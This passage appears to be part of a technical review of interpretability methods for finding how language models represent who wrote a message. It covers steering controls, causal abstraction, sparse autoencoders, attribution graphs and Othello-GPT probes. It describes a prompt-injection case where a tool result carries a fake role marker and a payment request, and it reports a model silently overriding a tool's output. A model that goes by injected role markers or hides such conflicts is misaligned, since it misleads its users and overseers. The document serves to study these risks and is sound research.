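An edit that makes a model answer at random will also make it claim fewer of its own messages, so the edited direction will look necessary whether or not it is. Researchers commonly guard against this by repeating the edit with random directions of equal size. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied 72 cases in which a perturbation had made a model fail. Adding half the difference between the activations of the unperturbed run and the failed run rescued 51.4% of the cases, compared with 2.8% for random vectors of the same length and 1.6% for random vectors at right angles to the correction. Each correction came from that case's own unperturbed run, so the result does not show that one vector would work for all cases.

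Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost at right angles to any direction that matters. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees, so Luo and colleagues scaled all their vectors to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They compared the steering vector with 320 directions of each of three kinds: fully random directions, random directions within the eight along which activations vary most, and vectors rebuilt from the same pairs after randomly swapping the two members of some pairs. The steering vector's effect was 4.23.

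| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Random within main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Rebuilt with swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The steering vector did not beat the rebuilt directions by the margin the researchers had set in advance. However, the four rebuilt directions with larger effects had cosines above 0.80 with the steering vector (1 means the same direction), so the control had left in much of what it was supposed to remove. The easy control therefore provides little evidence about whether the vector is specific to the intended concept, and the strict control partly compares the vector with near copies of itself.

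When researchers test the effect of removing chosen directions, a control is fairer if the directions it removes carry a similar share of the activation, as well as being equal in number. Eight random directions in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions carry on average 0.16% of the squared length of an activation, but eight chosen directions may carry far more. Removing the chosen directions could therefore have a larger effect just because the model uses them a lot, for whatever purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own control.

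Further controls test whether the edit changes only what it should. The model should still correctly answer questions unrelated to authorship, such as a multiplication. If these questions use the same answer format as the authorship question, they also show whether the edit merely makes the model favour option A. Swapping the coordinates of two other categories, such as user and system messages, should not make the model claim to have written either. If it does, the model may be reacting to any change in its internal state, not specifically to a representation that marks text as its own.

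The edit should also change the network's behavior on a second task that depends on the source. If it changes only the answer to "Who wrote this?", it may have made the word "you" more likely without changing how the network represents the source. Li and colleagues used all of these controls when they exchanged coordinates between message roles.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this approach to test a whole hypothesis about how a network computes, rather than the effect of one edit. The researcher writes a simple causal model with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the simple model and changing its counterpart in the network should always produce the same output.

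The three toy networks that compute a caution score are convenient for this test. The causal model computes *o* (1 for a message from outside) and *i* (1 for a message with an instruction) separately, then adds them to get the score. If the base is the model's own message with an instruction and the donor is an outside message without one, both score 1. Giving the base the donor's value of *o* raises the causal model's score to 1 + 1 = 2.

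Network A, which keeps *o* and *i* in separate units, also gives 2 when its first unit takes the donor's value. Network B stores only the sum, so its hidden state is the same for the two messages and no exchange can change its score. In network C, which stores the sum and an unused copy of *o*, exchanging the copy leaves the score at 1.

In real networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a single unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of activation space in which swapping some of the coordinates between runs produces the outputs that the causal model predicts. Researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps for which the network's answer matches the causal model's.

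The result can depend on which mappings the researcher allows. In network C, the researcher can use *o* and "sum minus *o*" as coordinates and exchange the first while holding the second fixed. The base's units then change from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the score becomes 2. This works for every pair of messages. The mapping is linear and invertible but is not a rotation, and no rotation gives a perfect match.

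| Mappings allowed | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | Match | No match | No match |
| Rotations | Match | No match | No match |
| Any invertible linear map | Match | No match | Match |

The successful exchange in network C takes the source from a unit that does not affect the output and writes the change into the unit that does. Researchers have long debated whether such a result is a discovery about the network or an artefact of the method.

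### Edits that work through dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) started the debate with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning always zero here, so only the third unit passes the input through to the output.

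Suppose the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in a run with x = 1 is replaced with its value from a donor run with x = 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the edit had transferred the input. But the direction does not involve the third unit. The difference between the runs along this direction comes from the disconnected unit, and the edit uses that difference to activate the dormant unit.

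Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, so the right answer is the name that appears only once. The model's answer depends on which name came first. The researchers used DAS to train two directions for this order, one in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little and one in the residual stream. In the table, a 100% reduction means that the model on average no longer preferred the right name.

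| Activations exchanged | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

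When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that later layers cannot read, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was a faithful representation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves only 20% of the direction's effect, so the exchange gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the correct answer too. They argue that it detects the ordinary geometric fact that activations also vary in directions that later layers ignore.

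They also disagree with Makelov and colleagues about the GPT-2 result. They think that if an edit flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, the method has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters because several components usually share a signal, and three components with effects this strong would together reliably change the answer.

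Wu and colleagues' calculation shows that the test for a disconnected part is not enough on its own, because it doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect when transferring the whole layer had none in the expected direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the comparison between a part's effect and the whole's as the standard. They prove that when an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of exchanging the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of exchanging the whole. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

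They trace most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which rewards ever larger effects on the output. In fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they changed only this objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of the whole activation. At the last state before the output, the effects of the learned directions fell from far above that level to close to it. Directions found from activations alone, such as a difference of means, avoid this pressure because they are not selected for their effect.

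Comparing a part's effect with the whole's is a useful check, but it would not reveal the dormant pathway in the toy network, because the suspicious direction changes the output by 4, as much as the whole hidden state does. The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4 and the third unit changes it by 4, so these two effects cancel and the total is still 4.

A related problem can arise without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction it normally uses to choose between "is" and "are". A mapping that combines the neuron with this direction makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. DAS found such false features in tasks on grammatical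 agreement and two-digit addition when it used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

They conclude that matching a causal model under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. An authorship study could go wrong in the same way if its mapping combined a direction for writing style with one that controls the answer "I wrote it".

### Mappings that can match almost anything

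The problem is much worse when the mapping may be non-linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few assumptions, unrestricted invertible mappings can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that every layer preserves all information about the input. Network B violates it, which is why no mapping could make the algorithm fit that network. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that every layer can still produce every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

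The researchers tested the mappings on the name-completion task, using Pythia language models and a causal model that tracks the order of the names. Non-linear mappings reached near-perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. Such a result cannot show that the network has learned to track the order, because the mapping has enough capacity to compute the order itself, just as a flexible probe can.

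The theorem proves only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The paper describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. This is a weaker reply to the theorem than it seems, because the experiments measured interchange accuracy on held-out examples.

Allowing only linear mappings works better. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings approached a perfect match only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. A linear match is therefore evidence about what the network has learned, provided the same procedure fails on an untrained copy.

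The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain one. As with probes, a linear search could miss a non-linear variable, while a sufficiently flexible search would report a variable whether or not it was there.

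### How far a causal result generalises

An edit can pass every control and still support only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability claims generalise only as far as the causal evidence behind them. In their example, replacing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests. This shows that intervening at that layer affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the layer contains *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work against new prompts designed to get round it. A claim about one past conversation, such as that a different internal state would have made the model refuse, needs stronger evidence than an average over many prompts.

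The data also limit which explanations an experiment can separate. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together, a method can recover only their combination. The same problem arises if a message's role tag and style always change together. If researchers fit and test the directions on short chat messages, they would have to repeat the exchange on tool results and long agent transcripts before relying on it there.

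## Can circuit analysis say how a distinction is computed?

A circuit claim identifies the tokens where information about who wrote a message enters the network, the attention heads and MLP units that move and transform it, and the components that read the result. Probes and exchanges of activations don't show how that information reached a layer. For example, two chat models could have equally effective internal signals for "this came from the user", although one computes the signal from the role tag and the other infers it from the wording. A circuit claim would distinguish the two. Toy network C stored the source of a message without using it, and a diagram of its connections would have shown immediately that nothing reads the second unit.

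### A circuit that looks up the role tag

Edelman and colleagues designed a small transformer by hand to do one part of a chat model's job. While writing a reply, it must identify whether the message it is answering came from the user or from a tool. Each message consists of a start marker, a role tag, a colon, the content and an end marker. Users and tools cannot insert the real start marker, but they can include a lookalike, which the network receives as ordinary text.

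The transformer has two layers with one attention head each. A head gives every position up to the current one a score Sⱼ and turns the scores into weights,

aⱼ = exp(Sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

It then brings in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A position whose score is several points above all the others gets nearly all the weight.

The first head attends to the previous token. At position j, its score for position k is −λ(j − k − 1)², which is highest at k = j − 1. When λ is large, the head attends only to that token. It records sⱼ = 1 if the token is a real start marker and fⱼ = 1 if the token is a lookalike. The network needs this step because the word "user" has the same embedding in a role tag as in the middle of a web page.

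The second head looks for the latest role tag, using the score

Sⱼ = κj + β(nⱼ + sⱼ + ηfⱼ),

where nⱼ is 1 for the words "user" and "tool" and 0 for all other tokens. The first term favours recent positions. The second favours role words that follow a marker, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a lookalike counts. From the position it selects, the head copies +1 for "user" or −1 for "tool".

Suppose a tool returns a web page that contains a lookalike marker, the word "user" and a request to pay someone. The table gives the second head's scores for κ = 1 and β = 20. The reply's own tag is "model", and every other position scores 21 or less.

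| Position and token | Role word | After real marker | After lookalike | Score if η = 0 | Score if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "tool" (the true tag) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 5, "user" (in the web page) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| 10, "model" (the reply's tag) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If η is 0, the true tag gets over 99.99% of the weight and the output is almost exactly −1, which indicates a tool. If η is 1, the word in the web page gets 95% of the weight and the output is +0.91, which indicates the user. Edelman and colleagues prove that if the other settings are large enough, the version with η = 0 identifies the true source in any conversation up to a fixed length, whatever text an attacker inserts. If the second head also treated "model" as a role word, it would find the tag of the message being written, which a network needs to mark a message as its own.

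A researcher could test this description in a trained network. Changing the true tag from "tool" to "user" should reverse the second head's output. Switching off the first head should stop the second from distinguishing a tag from an ordinary word. In the example, this would lower the scores of "tool" and "user" to 22 and 25, so the "user" in the web page would outscore the true tag even with η at 0.

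### Why training need not find it

Ordinary conversations contain no lookalike markers, so fⱼ, which η multiplies, is 0 at every position. Changing η therefore has no effect on the hidden states or outputs. As a result, the training data doesn't push the optimiser towards the safe version, and a researcher who records activations on similar data can't tell which version the network has learned.

Wording is another possible shortcut. With different settings, the first head of the same transformer gives each word a score of ln(p_user/p_tool) and averages the scores, where p_user and p_tool are the word's frequencies in user messages and tool results. A word three times as common in user messages scores about 1.1, which counts as evidence for the user. The second head then reads this average instead of the tag.

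Edelman and colleagues prove what their hand-set weights compute, but not that training would produce those weights. When they trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations, it first relied on content. After training against misleading content, it relied on role words, whether they followed real or fake markers. So even if a simple circuit is correct, whether a trained model uses it has to be tested.

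### Sparse autoencoders

In the hand-built circuit, every number has a known meaning. Activations in a trained model come without labels, and single units often respond to several things that seem unrelated. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned directions:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, with fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ).

Each pair of vectors eᵢ and dᵢ is a feature. The first detects it in the activation and the second, which has length 1, writes it back. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but training pushes most of the strengths fᵢ to zero by minimising

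L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the use of features. Newer versions keep only the largest feature activations, or set those below a learned threshold to zero. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

This loss does not depend on which signals the network uses. In the simplest case, where the directions are at right angles, a signal of length *a* gets the strength *f* that minimises (*a* − *f*)² + α*f*, which is *a* − α/2, or zero if *a* is smaller than α/2. With α = 0.4, a signal of length 1 appears at strength 0.8 and a signal of length 0.15 disappears. A faint signal of authorship could therefore disappear even if later layers depended on it.

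What the reconstruction leaves out can matter a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions of the time made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but thought it was hard to convert the result into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

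### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists the features present at one place but doesn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer, with the loss

L = ‖MLP(x) − Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

Because its features replace a step of the computation, researchers can follow connections between them. An earlier feature adds its strength times dᵢ·eⱼ, the dot product of its writing vector and a later feature's reading vector, to the later feature's input at the same token. For example, if the strength is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the predicted word, and usually leaves out the small ones.

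The graph has gaps too. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce enters it as unexplained error terms. The usual method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there, which matters most for the role lookup. A graph of the example could show "tool" contributing to the output without showing that the head attended to it because a real marker came before it.

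These graphs can still reveal computation that a model's reply does not show, as in an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph, built here from autoencoder features, contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was already active while the model read the problem. Although the model had delegated the calculation, it drew more strongly on its own early result than on the tool's when writing the answer.

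### Who is speaking in the assistant's slot?

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder study of a model's own voice, compares three kinds of reply from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google: 7,500 replies as the ordinary assistant, 30,000 as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and 5,000 stories. Every reply had the same role tag, so the comparison concerns the speaker's character, not the label on the message.

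The researchers recorded autoencoder features at three of the model's 34 layers, on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply and on the words "you" and "I". They kept features active in at least 40% of samples (60% for the pronouns) and dropped those about equally common in all settings. For the tokens between messages, they also dropped features that disappeared when they reworded the instruction, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".

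They then steered with each remaining feature in both directions on 12 prompts, producing 72 outputs per feature in six groups of 12. A second language model judged the effects, and a feature passed if it changed at least 10 of the 12 outputs in two or more groups. At the earliest of the three layers, 108 of 11,755 features passed, compared with 225 of 31,357 at the second and 196 of 26,364 at the third.

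Fifteen of the surviving features made replies more like the assistant's. Six gave characters the assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassurance, and others made characters describe themselves as an AI. The researchers also found features linked to immersed speech, in which the model speaks as a character without commenting from outside. They repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained autoencoders. The table shows how often features of each type were active.

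| Features | Assistant | Characters | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant habits, Gemma (average of six) | 81.8% | 56.6% | At most 2.2% |
| Assistant habits and identity, Llama (average of nine) | 74.2% | 56.4% | At most 0.1% |
| Immersed speech, Gemma (one feature) | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% |
| Immersed speech, Llama (one feature) | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of assistant features and adds its own, while the people in a story lack that core. The activity rates alone are weak support for this. The assistant and the characters were answering emotional messages, two-thirds of which were identical apart from the instruction to play a role. The story prompts only asked for a story, so a feature for comforting the user was unlikely to be active there anyway. The steering results are better evidence because steering adds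 the features to stories directly. All but one of the habit features changed the assistant and the characters but not the people in stories.

As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random directions at each layer. Between 40% and 72% of these also passed the test for a consistent effect, so passing it means little. But none of the random directions made the model more like the assistant, which suggests that this effect is specific to the features. Removing single features rarely changed the behaviour, which the researchers attribute to other features carrying the same information. The results show that the features can make the model more like the assistant, but not that the model needs any one of them. They also don't identify a circuit, because the researchers don't trace what activates the features.

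### Do the features tell us more than a probe?

For a distinction that researchers can label in advance, a plain probe is usually at least as good as one trained on sparse autoencoder features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary classifiers, then chose again after adding probes on autoencoder features to the candidates. They chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data.

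Features gave no meaningful average gain when good training data was scarce, whether the researchers cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one class rare or flipped up to half the labels. In eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, plain logistic regression did better. Some features responded to accidental patterns in the training data. A probe for the phrase "living room" used one feature for mentions of living rooms and another for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight features raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024.

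Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Its probes for harmful intent in user messages did worse on new kinds of data when they used autoencoder features. Autoencoders adapted to chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

A more basic doubt concerns the labels people give to features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Under an automated labelling procedure, the resulting features scored about as interpretable as those of trained models. As with probes on untrained networks, a feature that seems to mean "assistant message" may only follow the role tag. The random directions in the study of speakers do not rule this out,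 because they test the steering effect, not whether training created the feature.

These comparisons start with a labelled question, which is what probes are designed for. Autoencoders can also help find distinctions that nobody has labelled, as Danilov and colleagues did with immersed speech. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also match autoencoders at spotting accidental correlations and faulty datasets. In authorship experiments, researchers usually know who wrote each message, so a probe should come first. Autoencoder features are more useful for finding out what else the probe's direction contains.

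A different defence is to analyse the original network directly, without a replacement. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network, were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% are after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. The essay calls its claim about neurons a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If it holds, researchers could trace authorship through the original network and avoid the errors a replacement introduces. They would still need to show which neurons represent the distinction and which parts of the network use them.

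### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often define a circuit as a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when they disable everything else. More than one circuit can meet this definition. Suppose two attention heads both copy the role tag, and the network treats a message as the user's if either copy indicates the user. Each head is sufficient, so there are two different minimal circuits, and a researcher who stops after finding one will miss the backup head.

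The same circuit can also have several descriptions. A unit that only receives the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) could be computing OR or XOR, which differ only on (1, 1). The two versions of the role lookup have the same problem, since they differ only when someone types a lookalike marker.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched small networks trained on logical functions. They found that many circuits reproduced the behaviour and that many interpretations fitted a single circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Exhaustive search is impossible in a large language model, so researchers normally report the first circuit that passes their tests.

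Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary to predict and control a network. This argument holds as long as the rival circuits make the same predictions for the inputs of interest. For a claim about authorship, those inputs include forged tags and copied text, where rival circuits are most likely to disagree.

### Translating activations into text

A newer group of methods produces words without first finding a circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation, z. The second reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

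L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The explanations eventually accounted for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations but doesn't require the text to be true or readable. To make the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested whether the explanations hid information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

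A bigger problem is that a substantial share of the explanations' claims about the input text were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but no comparable record exists for checking a claim such as "the model thinks it wrote this".

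Interventions can partly check these explanations. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt in which the user asked for an odd number but the developer's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually chose an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, rebuilt a vector from each version and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence than an edit that names the desired answer would provide, because the edit mentioned only the reward. In the rigged-tool case, the explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this.

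The training data also limits what the method can show about authorship. About 95% of the text for the Claude versions resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. None of it was on-policy, meaning written by the model being explained, so the method must generalise beyond its training data to explain what happens inside a model when it reads words it has just chosen. The method also cannot identify which part of an activation led to a claim, or show how the network computed it. Each activation takes roughly 500 tokens to explain, so applying the method to every token of a long transcript would take too much compute.

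Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs less compute, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn an activation into a list of related words. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. A list of words can express less than a sentence, but a linear map has less capacity to add made-up details.

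Research priorities have moved in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team reported that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of a network's mechanisms to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text less useful for monitoring. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

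## Do networks trained on games separate their own side from others?

Games are a good way to test whether a network distinguishes self from other, because the rules determine the true state of the game after every move. Researchers have done the most work on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs, so a single move can change who owns a disc several squares away.

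### A network that predicts legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The network was trained only to predict the next move and was never given the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a copy whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

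The researchers then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained copy. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but over 25% on the untrained one. These probes therefore could not work out the board from the moves alone, although they might still have been combining simpler facts that the network had computed.

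To test whether the network used the board state that the non-linear probe found, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise restored part of the original board. They then counted errors, meaning legal moves on the edited board that the network failed to predict and illegal ones that it predicted. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach, which shows that the network uses the board state the probe finds.

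### How the wrong label hid a simple code

These results seemed to show that the network stored the board non-linearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes some neurons that were active on every second move, which suggested otherwise. One neuron responded to white on D1 and black on E2 when Black was about to play, and to the opposite colours when White was. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the side to move.

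In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the side to move.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
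| Probe with a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the side to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then *m*·*t*, with +1 for black. If the network stores *m* along a direction, a high value means a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is, so the direction is almost uncorrelated with colour over a whole game. This is a real example of the exclusive-or problem, and Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes solved it by multiplying *m* by *t*. In support of this, a linear probe fitted only to one side's moves was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well for the other side once Nanda reversed its output.

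A probe could score about 75% by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the others, because about half the squares are empty in an average position. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a stricter comparison with a classifier that receives only the record of who placed each disc and ignores all flips. This classifier reaches 80% on the black and white labels, above the linear probe's 74% in the same analysis. On the "mine" and "yours" labels it reaches 81%, but the linear probe reaches 99%. Only the probe for "mine" and "yours" therefore gives evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

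A linear probe for "user" and "assistant" could fail in the same way if a network marked messages relative to the current speaker.

The new labels also simplified the interventions. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. Changing a disc's owner this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02, which shows that the network also uses the linear code.

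### Decodable in more places than it is used

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different depths. A single-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network (91%). But editing this internal board did not change the predicted moves as expected. In the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes were 99.5% accurate there. In both cases, little computation remains after the edit to turn the board into legal moves. As in toy network C, the network contains the information but does not use it.

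The two studies differ on how well edits work late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mostly in early positions. Nanda and colleagues edited all the layers and still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11 after move 30. They also found that, late in a game, the network often computes the right moves before its internal board is correct on all 64 squares, so it may use a simpler method for nearly full boards alongside its main one.

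Othello-GPT seems to hold only one linear copy of the board, at least where researchers have looked. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes removing, after layer 5, the two directions that separate the three states of a square. Probe accuracy was 99.4% before the removal, and a newly fitted probe reached only 33% afterward, which is chance for three options. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it similarly.

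### "Mine" means the side to move

Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so a disc that counts as "mine" before one move counts as "yours" before the next. If every disc changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so a network that encodes ownership relative to the side to move needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every second move. Some attend to moves by the side to move, and others to moves by its opponent. Counting back from the latest move is enough to distinguish the two players' moves, unless a player has had to pass.

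The "mine" code also doesn't record a choice. A random generator produced the training games by picking uniformly among the legal moves, so a well-trained network gives every legal move about the same probability. That probability is therefore almost useless for telling who chose a move. Of the three senses of authorship, the code is closest to the label on a message, because it depends only on whose turn it was. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the more neutral terms "current" and "opponent".

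They also asked whether the directions for the 64 squares have a common structure. Their probe gives each square *s* a vector r and each state *c* (current, opponent or empty) a vector f that is the same for all squares. It turns the activation into a matrix B and scores each combination as

score(*s*, *c*) = rₛᵀ B f꜀.

The probe needed only two numbers per state to reach 99% accuracy. One number mainly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player from the opponent. Edits based on the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

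This is thin evidence that a single "mine" variable serves the whole board. The new probe has 56,582 weights and the ordinary linear probe has 98,304. But only the differences between the ordinary probe's three scores matter, so it needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 weights, which makes the real saving about 14%. With square vectors of full length, the new probe could represent 64 unrelated pairs of directions equally well.

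### Agents with partners

Othello-GPT isn't a player in any of its games. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied networks that each control one agent. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which actions earn rewards. Three agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks. They were rewarded for having an agent at every landmark and penalised for collisions, so each agent had to go where the others would not.

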